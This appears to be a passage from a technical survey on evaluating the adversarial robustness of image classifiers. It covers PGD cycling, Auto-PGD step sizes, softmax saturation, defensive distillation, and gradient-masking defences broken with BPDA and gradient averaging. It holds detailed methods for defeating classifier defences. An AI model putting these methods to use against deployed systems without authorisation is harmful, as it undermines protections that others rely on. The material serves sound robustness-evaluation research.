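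An attacker who watches only the loss can't tell whether a search has reached a maximum or is oscillating near one. In the one-pixel example, the loss levels off at −0.01 after a single step and never reaches its maximum of 0. The same ambiguity applies to the 20-step PGD runs in *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026), which used α = ε/4 on small networks that classify pictures of clothing. The loss levelled off before the last step, and Durgule took this to mean that 20 steps were enough to approximate convergence.

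### Cycles

If the attack starts at the original image and α = ε/4, each coordinate's offset is a multiple of ε/4. Clipping to the budget preserves this, because ε and −ε are also multiples of ε/4. A coordinate therefore has nine possible offsets, from −ε to ε in steps of ε/4. A pixel close to 0 or 1 can have a few others, because clipping to the pixel range may leave it between these steps, but the number is still finite.

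If the network computes the same gradient every time it receives the same image, each image determines the next one. A search that returns to an earlier image therefore repeats the same steps from then on, and if that cycle contains no adversarial example, further steps can't find one. Because the number of possible images is finite, every endless run must eventually repeat, but not necessarily within a practical number of steps. For a CIFAR-10 image, the nine offsets allow 9³⁰⁷², or about 10²⁹³¹, combinations, and an attack of 1,000 steps visits at most 1,001 of them. Finding out whether runs repeat early requires an experiment.

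Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, ran that experiment on 12 robust models from RobustBench: five for ImageNet, three for CIFAR-10 and four for CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. They started at the original image, used α = ε/4 and allowed up to 1,000 steps. Their program stored a short fingerprint of every perturbation and stopped when one came up again. It also stopped as soon as the model mislabelled the image. Stopping at repeats left the measured robust accuracy of all 12 models unchanged, but the savings varied greatly:

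| Models | Steps saved | Median steps on images that survived |
|---|---|---|
| four ImageNet, two CIFAR-100, two CIFAR-10 | 90% to 96% | 33 to 88 |
| one ImageNet, one CIFAR-10 | 42% and 46% | 578 and 442 |
| two CIFAR-100 | less than 2% | 1,000 |

On eight of the models, a typical failed search began to repeat itself within 90 steps, and the rest of a 1,000-step run would have been wasted. On two others, most failed searches never repeated. Doldo and colleagues don't explain the difference. Because early cycling isn't universal, anyone who wants to rely on it has to check for it.

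Successful attacks were much shorter, with a median of three steps for 11 of the models and two for the other. After three steps of ε/4, no coordinate has moved by more than three-quarters of the budget, so at least half of the successful attacks didn't need the full budget. Doldo and colleagues also raised the limit from 500 steps to 1,000 on the seven CIFAR models, which lowered robust accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points on each, including the two that rarely cycled.

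Doldo and colleagues show several cycles in attacks on Carmon2019, a CIFAR-10 network that Carmon and others trained with extra unlabelled data. One run began alternating between two images after 845 steps, and another began rotating through four after 934. Cycles of four or more images were much more common on the CIFAR datasets than on ImageNet.

For one two-image cycle, they also report the cosine similarity between the signs of successive gradients, which is 1 when all signs match and −1 when all differ. It settled at about 0.7. No gradient entry was zero, so the similarity is the share of signs that match minus the share that differ, and about 15% of the signs must have flipped at every step. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, so roughly 460 of them kept switching back and forth. The others must have been at the limits of their ranges, because a coordinate pushed the same way at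 every step moves until clipping stops it.

Durgule treats a negative cosine similarity between successive gradients as a sign of oscillation. Doldo and colleagues compared only the gradients' signs, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Still, the Carmon2019 example suggests that a search can be trapped in a cycle while most of its directions stay the same.

Doldo and colleagues suggest that the search is often moving toward a maximum outside the box while clipping holds it on the surface. They found no cycles in the interior, but an image is on the surface as soon as one of its coordinates reaches its limit, which is nearly certain with thousands of coordinates. Some of the switching coordinates could still be stepping over a best value well inside their own ranges, as in the one-pixel example.

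Once a run cycles, it will find nothing new, but a restart from another point might. Doldo and colleagues tested this on the seven CIFAR models by jumping to a random point whenever a cycle appeared, with a total of 500 steps per image. Compared with a single run, this lowered robust accuracy by 0.10 to 0.34 percentage points on five models and made almost no difference on the two that rarely cycled. Another run of the same search could therefore break few of the images that survived the first.

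### How Auto-PGD adapts its steps

Croce and Hein designed Auto-PGD (APGD) to avoid both oscillation and the need to choose a step size. It begins with large steps, which let it explore the box, and reduces them when progress slows. Let η be the current step size. Each iteration first computes an ordinary PGD step,

z = Clip(xₖ + η · sign(∇L(xₖ))),

and then combines it with the previous move:

xₖ₊₁ = Clip(xₖ + 0.75(z − xₖ) + 0.25(xₖ − xₖ₋₁)).

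The last term is called *momentum*. With it, the search takes a full step when two successive moves point in the same direction, but only half a step when they point in opposite directions, because they partly cancel. In the one-pixel example with α = 0.02, the search would go from 0.04 to 0.03 instead of back to 0.02, landing exactly on the peak only because of the numbers in the example.

The first step size is 2ε, the full width of the box, so the first step sends every coordinate with a nonzero gradient to its limit. The algorithm then reviews its progress at a series of checkpoints. In a run of 100 steps, these come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each checkpoint it halves η if either of these conditions holds:

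- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The algorithm didn't halve η at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far hasn't risen since then.

The search also returns to the image with the highest loss so far whenever it halves η. With eight checkpoints, η can fall from 2ε to as low as ε/128. For ε = 8/255, this is a drop from 16 brightness levels to 1/16 of a level.

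The two conditions catch different cycles. In a cycle of two images, at most half of the steps can raise the loss, so the first condition is enough. A cycle of four images could raise the loss three times and then drop back, which just passes the 75% test. But repeating a cycle can't raise the highest loss found so far, so the second condition catches it.

The checkpoints are spread over the whole run in fixed proportions, so the first phase of large steps lasts 220 steps in a 1,000-step run and 22 in a 100-step run. Croce and Hein found that the loss rises more slowly in the longer run but ends up higher. Plain PGD doesn't adapt its step size to the length of the run. In their tests, its loss soon levelled off unless the steps were extremely small, and those didn't produce better results either. They conclude that the number of iterations is a misleading measure of an attack's strength.

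*SORA* (2026), an adversarial training method, also adapts the step size, using an estimate of the loss's curvature.

### How much the step rule matters

Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models, using three step sizes, each with and without momentum. Every attack ran five times for 100 steps. With cross-entropy as the loss, APGD gave a lower robust accuracy than the best of the six on 32 models, and two other losses gave similar counts. The average gain was modest. The best single version of PGD, with momentum and α = ε/4, reduced average robust accuracy to 54.84%, and APGD reduced it to 54.00%.

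Here are four of the models, with robust accuracy in per cent and PGD without momentum:

| Model | PGD, α = ε/10 | PGD, α = ε/4 | PGD, α = 2ε | APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 44.93 | 44.83 | 46.46 | 44.56 |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 90.75 | 90.88 | 91.97 | 89.40 |
| Carmon2019, CIFAR-10 | 62.01 | 61.86 | 63.15 | 61.47 |
| Feature scattering, CIFAR-10 | 67.38 | 66.79 | 57.31 | 62.03 |

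On the first three, the two smaller step sizes gave nearly the same result, and APGD improved on them slightly. On the ten most robust CIFAR-10 models in the comparison, APGD beat PGD with α = ε/4 by 0.03 to 0.86 percentage points. The gains on MNIST were often larger.

On the last model, which uses a defence called feature scattering, the largest step works best by almost ten points. With α = 2ε, every step sends each coordinate to one edge or the other, so the search jumps between corners of the box. Croce and Hein suspect that defences like this one distort the loss so much that its gradient is a poor guide, and that the jumping then works as something like an informed random search. The largest step still gave a robust accuracy of 57.31%, while AutoAttack brought the same model down to 36.64%. A poor choice of step size can therefore add several points to a measured robust accuracy, but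 most of the error in this case has another cause.

Doldo and colleagues dispute APGD's advantage, arguing that the original comparison was unfair to PGD because it may have spent much of each 100-step run cycling when it could have restarted. The objection is reasonable, but their own experiment with restarts suggests that the effect is small, at most about a third of a percentage point.

They also ran both attacks on the seven CIFAR models with up to 500 steps per image, and report that plain PGD often matches or beats APGD. On three models the results differed by 0.2 to 1.2 points, and APGD did better on two of those. On the other four, APGD left robust accuracy 7 to 11 points higher than PGD did, which would make it a much weaker attack.

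One of those four is Carmon2019, which Croce and Hein had also tested. Both papers give its accuracy on unaltered images as 89.69%, and both use ε = 8/255 and cross-entropy, so their results should be close:

| Source | Attack | Steps per image | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croce and Hein | PGD, α = ε/4 | 5 runs of 100 | 61.86% |
| Doldo and colleagues | PGD, α = ε/4 | up to 500 | 62.02% |
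| Croce and Hein | APGD | 1 run of 100 | 61.74% |
| Croce and Hein | APGD | 5 runs of 100 | 61.47% |
| Doldo and colleagues | APGD | 500 in total | 69.35% |

The PGD results agree to within 0.2 points, but the APGD results differ by almost eight. With five times as many steps, Doldo and colleagues' APGD did much worse than a single run by Croce and Hein. It also did worse than the gradient-free Square Attack, which had reduced the same model's accuracy to 66.63%. They say they used AutoAttack's own implementation, so the cause isn't clear, but a mistake in the setup or the counting is more likely than a real weakness of APGD.

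The other three large gaps are similar in size and involve models that Croce and Hein didn't test. They are weak evidence against APGD until someone reproduces them. Without these four models, the two papers largely agree. On most adversarially trained models, PGD with a sensible fixed step comes within about a point of APGD.

An evaluator can avoid most of the remaining error with little extra work by making the steps add up to at least 2ε, and preferably more, and by trying several step sizes or also running APGD. Doldo and colleagues recommend running PGD with cycle detection first, because it is fast, and using slower attacks only on the images where it fails.

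## Saturated losses: when the computed gradient is zero or wrong

A better step rule can't help if the computed gradient is wrong. With cross-entropy, this happens on images that the network classifies very confidently. The loss is then *saturated*, meaning that it and its gradient are so close to zero that the computer rounds some or all of the gradient to exactly zero.

### Why confidence shrinks the gradient

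The earlier formula for the input gradient gives the true class a weight of −(1 − pₜ) and each wrong class a weight of pᵢ. The wrong classes' probabilities add up to 1 − pₜ, so the formula simplifies to

∇CE = Σ pᵢ ∇(zᵢ − zₜ),

where the sum runs over the wrong classes and each ∇(zᵢ − zₜ) is the direction in which wrong class i gains fastest on the true class.

Let m be the margin, and let dᵢ be the distance from the highest wrong logit down to the logit of class i. For the strongest wrong class, dᵢ is zero. Softmax gives pᵢ = pₜ · e^(−m) · e^(−dᵢ), so

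∇CE = pₜ e^(−m) × Σ e^(−dᵢ) ∇(zᵢ − zₜ).

The factor in front of the sum shrinks exponentially as the margin grows, but it stays positive, so it doesn't change the sign of any gradient component. In exact arithmetic, BIM and PGD would still take full-size steps in a useful direction, even at a margin of 1,000.

### What the computer rounds away

Networks usually run in single precision, which stores each number in 32 bits. The smallest positive number in this format is 2⁻¹⁴⁹, or about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵. Results much smaller than that *underflow*, meaning they become zero. Just below 1, neighbouring numbers in this format are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart.

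Take an image with only one serious wrong class, whose weight in the gradient is then about e^(−m). The true class should have the same weight with a minus sign, and standard software computes it as pₜ − 1. In single precision, this gives:

| Margin | Exact size of both weights | Computed weight, wrong class | Computed weight, true class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | −4.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
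| 50 | 1.9 × 10⁻²² | 1.9 × 10⁻²² | 0 |
| 104 | 6.8 × 10⁻⁴⁶ | 0 | 0 |

At a margin of 10, PGD works normally. At 50, the gradient still contains the wrong-class term but not the true-class term. At 104, the whole gradient is zero, so the attack never leaves its starting point.

*A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) explains why the term is missing. Softmax computes pₜ as 1 / (1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin. In single precision, once e^(−m) falls below about 6 × 10⁻⁸, at a margin of about 16.6, adding it to 1 gives exactly 1. This effect, called *absorption*, makes pₜ exactly 1 and pₜ − 1 exactly 0. The wrong-class weights have e^(−m) in the numerator, where it is not added to 1, so they stay nonzero until they underflow.

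The missing term can reverse the direction of a step. Barron and colleagues give the example of logits 9, −9 and −9, with the first class correct. The gradient weights should be about −3.0 × 10⁻⁸, 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ and 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, but standard software returns zero for the first. Suppose that raising a certain pixel by one unit raises the three logits by 3, 1 and 1. An attacker should lower this pixel, because raising it helps the true class most, and the correct gradient is −6.1 × 10⁻⁸. Without the true-class term, the gradient is +3.0 × 10⁻⁸, so PGD raises the pixel by a full step and widens the true class's margin.

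The correct weights on the logits always add up to zero, so a change that raises all the logits equally cancels out. When the true-class weight is missing, such a change no longer cancels, and PGD may use its steps to change pixels that raise every logit together without raising any wrong class's logit relative to the true class's.

Yu and Xu (2023), in *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors*, calculated the margins at which the wrong-class weights underflow. The table lists these margins alongside those for absorption. Barron and colleagues give the absorption margins for single and double precision, and the same calculation gives the margin for half precision.

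| Format | True-class weight becomes zero | Wrong-class weights become zero |
|---|---|---|
| half precision (16 bits) | 7.6 | 16.64 |
| single precision (32 bits) | 16.6 | 103.28 |
| double precision (64 bits) | 36.7 | 744.44 |

The value 16.6 appears twice because 2⁻²⁴ happens to be both the smallest positive half-precision number and the largest number that disappears when added to 1 in single precision. These margins are approximate because several strong wrong classes together postpone absorption slightly, and some systems replace the smallest numbers with zero. That replacement would explain why Barron and colleagues put underflow in single precision at about 88 instead of 103.

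### Multiplying the last layer by 100

Multiplying all the weights and biases in a network's last layer by 100 makes every logit 100 times larger but keeps the order of the classes the same on every possible image. The network therefore makes the same predictions and has the same adversarial examples and true robust accuracy. But an image with a margin of 2 now has a margin of 200, where single-precision PGD gets a gradient of zero. PGD will miss adversarial examples that it used to find, so the measured robust accuracy will rise.

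Croce and Hein did the reverse with a real defence, a CIFAR-10 network trained by a method called neural level sets. They divided its logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 and attacked each version with 100 steps of PGD. With the original logits, almost every gradient entry was zero and the attack was ineffective. Dividing the logits alone gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness.

Yu and Xu measured the gap between the two highest logits on three CIFAR-10 defences. For a correctly classified image, this gap is the margin. The gaps were below 1 for a network trained with hypersphere embedding, below 10 for one trained with TRADES (a variant of adversarial training), and from the thousands to around 25,000 for the neural-level-sets network. Double precision wouldn't help the neural-level-sets network, since it underflows at a gap of 744. The other two networks aren't saturated, so saturation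 can't explain why PGD overestimates their robustness.

*Random Logit Scaling* (2026) uses this effect to defend against attackers who can see only the network's output scores. It multiplies the logits by a random positive number, which makes the attacker's objective fluctuate. The scaling leaves the predicted class unchanged, so it doesn't remove any adversarial examples. An attacker with access to the weights could use the unscaled logits.

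### Defensive distillation

The best-known case of saturation is *defensive distillation*, which Nicolas Papernot and others introduced in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015). It relies on the softmax *temperature* T, a number that divides the logits before softmax turns them into probabilities. A high temperature makes the probabilities more even. The defence has four steps:

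1. Train a first network at a high temperature, such as T = 100.
2. Record the probabilities that it gives each training image, such as 80% for a seven and 20% for a one.
3. Train a second network of the same design to reproduce those probabilities, again at temperature T.
4. Use the second network at T = 1.

Papernot and others reported that distillation cut an attack's success rate from 95% to under 0.5% on one network and shrank the gradients used in the attack by a factor of 10³⁰. Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that it also stopped FGSM.

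Papernot and others argued that a high temperature makes a network less sensitive to its input, and they expected this lower sensitivity to stay in the weights after the temperature returned to 1, though they called for further analysis. The derivatives of the probabilities do shrink as T rises if the logits are fixed, but a network whose logits will be divided by 100 can learn logits about 100 times larger. Removing the division in the last step then has much the same effect as multiplying the last layer by 100. Increasing the margin by only about 69 makes the gradient 10³⁰ times smaller.

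Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, measured the size of the logits on MNIST. Their absolute values added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in a network distilled at T = 100. Carlini and Wagner then modified an attack that distillation had stopped. The attack completely changes up to 112 pixels to make the network output a chosen wrong class, and it had succeeded on only 0.45% of images against the distilled network. They divided the logits by T before softmax, took the gradient of the resulting probabilities and made two smaller changes to how the attack picks pixels. The modified attack succeeded on 96.4% of images and changed 4.7% of the pixels on average. It succeeded on 86% of images against an undistilled network, so distillation had added no security.

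One version of the original attack avoided underflow by taking gradients of the logits themselves, which don't vanish. It still failed because it treated every change in a logit as equally important, even a change from −100 to −90 that leaves the class's probability at practically zero. Distillation made this mistake worse by enlarging the logits. A longer paper by Carlini and Wagner, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), found that two other standard attacks failed because their gradients were almost always exactly zero in 32-bit arithmetic. Its new attacks used a loss computed directly from the logits and succeeded on distilled networks every time. A year later, *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) accepted that attackers could evade the original defence and listed it among the methods that cause gradient masking.

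*Defeating Zero Gradients*, a tutorial for the attack library SecML-Torch, reproduces the failure with PGD on a distilled MNIST network. The attack uses ε = 0.3 and 200 steps of 0.005, more than enough to cross the box. The network still classifies all three test images correctly when the loss is cross-entropy, but misclassifies all three when the loss is a logit difference. Three images are enough to demonstrate the mechanism but too few to measure how often it occurs.

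*Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification* (2025) reports that networks trained at high temperatures have strong adversarial robustness, and that the gradients PGD follows on them are small and lack a clear direction. Saturation could produce the same pattern, so resistance to cross-entropy PGD is poor evidence that these networks are robust.

### Saturation without a defence

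Ordinary training can saturate a network too. Cross-entropy never reaches zero in exact arithmetic, so training can keep lowering it by enlarging the logits long after the network classifies every training example correctly. In 2024, Humayun and others found that networks trained far beyond that point suddenly became robust to PGD. They called this *delayed robustness* and saw it as a form of "grokking", in which a network begins to generalise long after it memorised its training data.

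van den Beemt, van Laarhoven and Loog (2026), in *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking*, reproduced the effect and tested a simpler explanation. They trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 for a million updates, without the normalisation layers that usually keep its internal values in check. Its measured robustness to PGD rose in large, sudden jumps. Then they attacked it with *ScaledPGD*, which shrinks the logits whenever the largest gap between any two exceeds 20. Practically none of the robustness was left.

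Repeating the training and the attack in double precision removed the delayed robustness on a small MNIST network. On the ResNet18, it still appeared, but later, because the logits grew fast enough to reach the limits of both formats within the million updates. Higher precision therefore postpones the failure but doesn't prevent it. It also makes every step slower, and avoiding underflow requires the extra precision throughout the backward pass, not just in the loss.

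In the double-precision MNIST network, absorption became steadily more common, but PGD kept working. This is weak evidence that the missing true-class term does less harm than complete underflow. Not all of the effect was numerical. The single-precision MNIST network kept some of its robustness even under the stronger attacks, and van den Beemt and colleagues can't say whether that remaining robustness was real. When they trained with squared error instead of cross-entropy, they traced the delayed robustness to unstable updates by the Adam optimiser.

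### Losses that don't saturate

The simplest remedy is to remove softmax from the attack and maximize the negated margin, known as the Carlini–Wagner loss. Its gradient is ∇(zᵢ − zₜ), where i is the strongest wrong class. Both logits have weights of magnitude one however confident the network is, so the weights cannot underflow.

In the longer paper, Carlini and Wagner compared seven losses on ordinary networks, using an attack that balances the loss against the size of the perturbation. Cross-entropy did worst, needing perturbations up to three times as large as the best loss. Its average gradient was about one millionth at the original image and one half at the nearest adversarial example, so no fixed weighting of loss against perturbation size suited the whole search. PGD doesn't have this particular problem because it discards the gradient's size.

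The Carlini–Wagner loss still grows with the logits, and Croce and Hein point out that an extreme rescaling could in principle mask its gradients too. Their *difference of logits ratio* (DLR) loss removes the scale:

DLR = −(zₜ − max zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎),

where max zᵢ is the highest wrong logit, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits of all the classes. For the earlier cat picture, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, the loss is −(2 − 1)/(2 − 0) = −0.5. Multiplying the logits by 100, or adding 100 to each, leaves it at −0.5. The loss lies between −1 and 0 while the label is right and is positive only when the label is wrong. It needs at least three classes. The targeted version replaces max zᵢ with the chosen class's logit and z₍₃₎ with the average of the third- and fourth-highest logits, so it needs at least four.

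Yu and Xu keep cross-entropy and rescale its input instead. Their loss is called MIFPE, for "minimize the impact of floating-point errors":

MIFPE = CE(T · z / Δ), with T = 1,

where Δ is the current gap between the two highest logits. Logits of 1,200, 1,000 and 900 become 6, 5 and 4.5, which softmax handles easily. The software treats Δ as a constant when it computes the gradient. If it didn't, the scaled gap would equal 1 for every image, and the gradient would contain no information about how to close it.

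Yu and Xu ran 100 steps of PGD, with momentum and shrinking steps, on two networks trained with neural level sets. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent:

| Loss | CIFAR-10, ε = 0.031 | MNIST, ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| no attack | 81.30 | 99.35 |
| cross-entropy | 79.12 | 99.28 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 40.07 | 94.68 |
| DLR | 45.10 | 95.09 |
| MIFPE | 40.06 | 94.67 |
| best known attack | 39.77 | 90.85 |

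On CIFAR-10, saturation accounts for almost all of the 39-percentage-point error. On MNIST, replacing the loss removes less than five points, and the remaining four must have other causes.

The gain doesn't depend on taking many steps. Another of Yu and Xu's tables lists 79.79% for 100 steps of PGD with cross-entropy but 49.76% for a single step of FGSM with MIFPE. The table is captioned as showing results for the TRADES network, but its AutoAttack result, 40.22%, is the one that Croce and Hein report for the neural-level-sets network.

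Two other remedies change cross-entropy less. ScaledPGD rescales the logits only when their spread exceeds 20, so on an unsaturated network it is ordinary PGD. Capping the spread at 20 prevents underflow but not always absorption. If all nine wrong logits were exactly 20 below the true one, the true-class weight would still round to zero. Barron and colleagues instead compute the true-class weight as minus the sum of the wrong-class weights, which keeps it accurate up to a margin of about 88. They designed this formula for training and didn't test it in attacks, but it should correct PGD's direction at margins between 16.6 and 88. It can't help with margins in the thousands.

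### Does rounding matter below the threshold?

Yu and Xu argue that rounding errors also weaken cross-entropy attacks on networks whose margins are far too small to cause underflow. They attacked the TRADES network with PGD, rescaling the logits before every step so that the gap between the top two equalled a chosen value T. In half precision, the attack was strongest near T = 1 and weaker on either side. Once T reached the underflow threshold, the measured robust accuracy equalled the ordinary accuracy. The rounding error they calculated for a two-class problem was also smallest near T = 1, and they conclude that rounding error determines the attack's strength.

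Their own comparison of floating-point formats is evidence against rounding error as the cause. In single and double precision, the results followed a similar pattern below the threshold, and the result of ordinary PGD hardly changed. Rounding errors are about four trillion times smaller in double precision than in half precision, so if they caused the effect, moving to double precision should have nearly eliminated it.

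A more likely explanation is that T changes how much weight the attack gives each wrong class. If c is the factor that multiplies the logits, class i has a weight of e^(−c·dᵢ) relative to the strongest wrong class. A large T makes c large, so nearly all the weight falls on the strongest wrong class. When T is close to zero, every wrong class gets nearly the same weight, including those with no chance of becoming the predicted class. A value near 1 may be a good compromise.

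This would also account for what Yu and Xu saw near the class boundary. On images where cross-entropy failed and MIFPE succeeded, cross-entropy quickly brought the margin close to zero, but the margin stayed positive. They again blame rounding, but near the boundary the leading probabilities are large, and single precision stores them to about seven digits. With MIFPE, c grows as the gap closes, so the attack concentrates on the closest competing class, while plain cross-entropy continues to push toward other classes as well.

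In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) replaced T = 1 with a value they recalculate at every step. They assume a fixed maximum rounding error and choose T to make the important part of the gradient as large as possible relative to that error. This assumption is reasonable for the true-class weight, which comes from subtracting two numbers near 1, but it doesn't fit the wrong-class weights, because floating-point rounding errors normally shrink with the number.

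For an image that the network still classifies correctly, their condition reduces to T = 1 + e^(−T) when there are only two classes, which gives T ≈ 1.28. With nine equally strong wrong classes, T is about 2.1. Both values are fairly close to the original. On the CIFAR-10 networks, the new loss usually lowered robust accuracy by less than 0.1 points compared with MIFPE, and on both ImageNet networks it did slightly worse than MIFPE. On one large CIFAR-10 network, it brought robust accuracy down to 65.95% after 100 steps, very close to AutoAttack's 65.87%.

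### Does it hurt to drop logits?

Yu and Xu object mainly that the Carlini–Wagner and DLR losses discard useful information. Carlini–Wagner uses two logits and DLR at most three, while cross-entropy and MIFPE use all of them. A wrong class that ranks fourth at the start may be the easiest to reach, but a loss that ignores its logit does not direct the attack towards it.

To test the objection, they scaled the TRADES network's logits so that underflow removed all but a chosen number of them from the gradient. The attack grew stronger as more logits contributed to the gradient. But including another logit requires a smaller scale, which also changes the weights of all the others. The added logit's weight is close to the smallest number the computer can store, usually far too small to change the sign of a gradient component. The improvement therefore more plausibly comes from the smaller scale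 than from the extra logit.

The results on the neural-level-sets networks don't support the objection either. The Carlini–Wagner loss uses only two logits, yet it came within 0.01 points of MIFPE on both datasets. DLR uses three and did five points worse on CIFAR-10.

The objection is stronger for unsaturated networks, where a few adversarially trained models look slightly more robust under either logit loss than under cross-entropy. Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026), in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, found that the losses can complement each other. They used cross-entropy only in APGD's initialisation, which computes the first gradient, and DLR for the rest of the run. On one CIFAR-10 network, this gave a robust accuracy of 67.67%, compared with 68.23% for DLR throughout, with the same amount of computation. The opposite order gave 69.55%.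 On a saturated network, the initial cross-entropy gradient could be zero, but the DLR steps after it would still work.

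## Models whose gradients mislead the attack

An attacker can get around a saturated loss by choosing a different loss, because the logits still respond to the image in a useful way. On some models the logits' own gradients are the problem. By the chain rule, any loss computed from the logits has the input gradient

∇L = Σ (∂L/∂zᵢ) ∇zᵢ,

where the sum runs over all classes. Saturation rounds the weights ∂L/∂zᵢ to zero but leaves the logit gradients ∇zᵢ intact. If the ∇zᵢ themselves are zero or point in useless directions, every loss built from the logits inherits the fault.

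*Gradient masking* is the property of a model whose gradients do not lead to adversarial examples that nevertheless exist. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, sorted the ways in which a defence can cause it into three classes:

- *Shattered gradients* don't exist or are incorrect, because the defence contains a non-differentiable operation or is numerically unstable. Softmax underflow would count as numerical instability.
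- *Stochastic gradients* come from defences with random parts. Each gradient describes one random draw, and the next prediction uses another.
- *Vanishing or exploding gradients* come from defences that run a network many times in a row. The chain rule multiplies the derivatives of all the steps. If each of 150 steps halves the derivative, the product is 2⁻¹⁵⁰, which single precision rounds to zero.

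Athalye and colleagues then examined nine defences from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018, all presented as robust to white-box attacks but without a proof. Seven relied on gradient masking, and new attacks broke six of those completely and one partly.

### Rounding the image

Rounding is the simplest case. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest multiple of 0.25 before passing the image to the classifier. One pixel has the value 0.36, the budget is 0.05, and the classifier's margin is 1.2 − 3v, where v is the rounded value. The attacker takes steps of 0.01:

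| Pixel | Rounded value | Margin | Exact slope of the margin | Slope if we ignore the rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0 | −3 |
| 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0 | −3 |
| 0.38 | 0.50 | −0.30 | 0 | −3 |

An adversarial example lies two steps away, but BIM never leaves the original image because the exact slope is zero at every point in the table. The rounded value changes only at 0.375, where it jumps and has no derivative. Switching from cross-entropy to the negated margin doesn't help, since the margin's slope is zero too.

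The last column shows the remedy. The attacker runs the defended model as usual to get the prediction, but treats rounding as the identity function, whose derivative is 1, during the backward pass. If g is the rounding and f the classifier, the attacker replaces the gradient of f(g(x)) with the gradient of f evaluated at g(x). In the example, this gives a slope of −3 for the margin, so the attack raises the pixel and succeeds at the second step.

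Athalye and colleagues call the general method *Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation* (BPDA). The attacker can replace any layer that lacks a useful gradient with a smooth function that behaves similarly, but only on the backward pass. Replacing the layer on the forward pass too would mean attacking a different model, which worked far worse or not at all against two of the defences. The substituted gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps.

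Rounding protects some pixels but makes others more vulnerable. A pixel at 0.50 can move anywhere between 0.45 and 0.55 and still round to 0.50, but changing a pixel from 0.36 to 0.38 moves its rounded value from 0.25 to 0.50. If pixel values are spread evenly, these effects cancel on average. With levels Δ apart and a smaller budget ε, a share ε/Δ of the pixels can cross a threshold in the direction the attacker wants, and each of those moves by Δ. The average change is therefore ε, the same as without rounding. If the classifier responds roughly linearly, rounding removes the gradient but otherwise does little to hinder the attacker.

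Guo and others proposed five image transformations as defences on ImageNet, including rounding to fewer brightness levels and JPEG compression. Athalye and colleagues attacked these two using the identity substitution, and report that their attacks cut accuracy to 0% even for the strongest of the five defences. They limited the perturbation's L2 norm rather than its largest coordinate.

### Masking by design

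*Thermometer encoding*, another of the nine defences, replaces each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000 because it exceeds the first six thresholds. The encoding has no useful derivative, so its designers built a special version of PGD to attack it. Under that attack, with ε = 0.031 on CIFAR-10, a network with the encoding alone kept 50% accuracy, and one that also used adversarial training kept 80%.

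For BPDA, Athalye and colleagues replaced each zero-or-one entry with the amount by which the pixel exceeds the threshold, clipped to between 0 and 1. (Their paper says that rounding this amount down recovers the encoding, but it must be rounded up.) Accuracy fell to 0% for the first network and to 30% for the second. A network with ordinary adversarial training and no encoding kept 47% accuracy under their attack. Adversarial training depends on strong attacks, and the masking had weakened the attack used to train the second network, leaving it less robust.

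*k-winners-take-all*, which Xiao, Zhong and Zheng proposed in 2019, disrupts the gradient inside the network instead of at its input. Each layer keeps its k largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. With k = 1, a layer with outputs of 2.01, 2.00 and 0.5 passes on 2.01, 0 and 0. If a tiny change to the image raises the second output to 2.02, the layer passes on 0, 2.02 and 0 instead. The logits can then jump because the next layer applies different weights to the second output than to the first.

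Unlike with rounding, the derivative here is usually nonzero, but it applies only to the current set of winners, and a full PGD step may change the winners in every layer. An attacker can smooth over the resulting jumps by estimating the overall slope from the loss at many random points near the current image. Tramèr and others broke the defence this way in 2020.

Averaging also works against random defences. If a defence applies a random transformation to the image, the attacker should increase the expected loss over all draws, whose gradient is the average of the gradients for each draw. One defence switched off randomly chosen units in every layer, and its designers had tested it with a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues averaged ten gradients at each step, fixed a numerical problem in the backward pass and reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% at ε = 0.031. Another defence randomly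 resized and padded ImageNet pictures. Its designers' best attack had left 32.8% accuracy, and they had called an attack over many more random patterns computationally impossible. Averaging over draws of the transformation reduced accuracy to 0.0%.

### Purification and the cost of exact gradients

A *purification* defence uses a generative model to clean an image before an ordinary classifier labels it. Recent versions use diffusion models, which produce images by removing noise in many small steps. The defence adds some noise to the image and then removes it, which is meant to remove the adversarial perturbation too. Because the process is random and has many steps, it can cause both stochastic and vanishing gradients.

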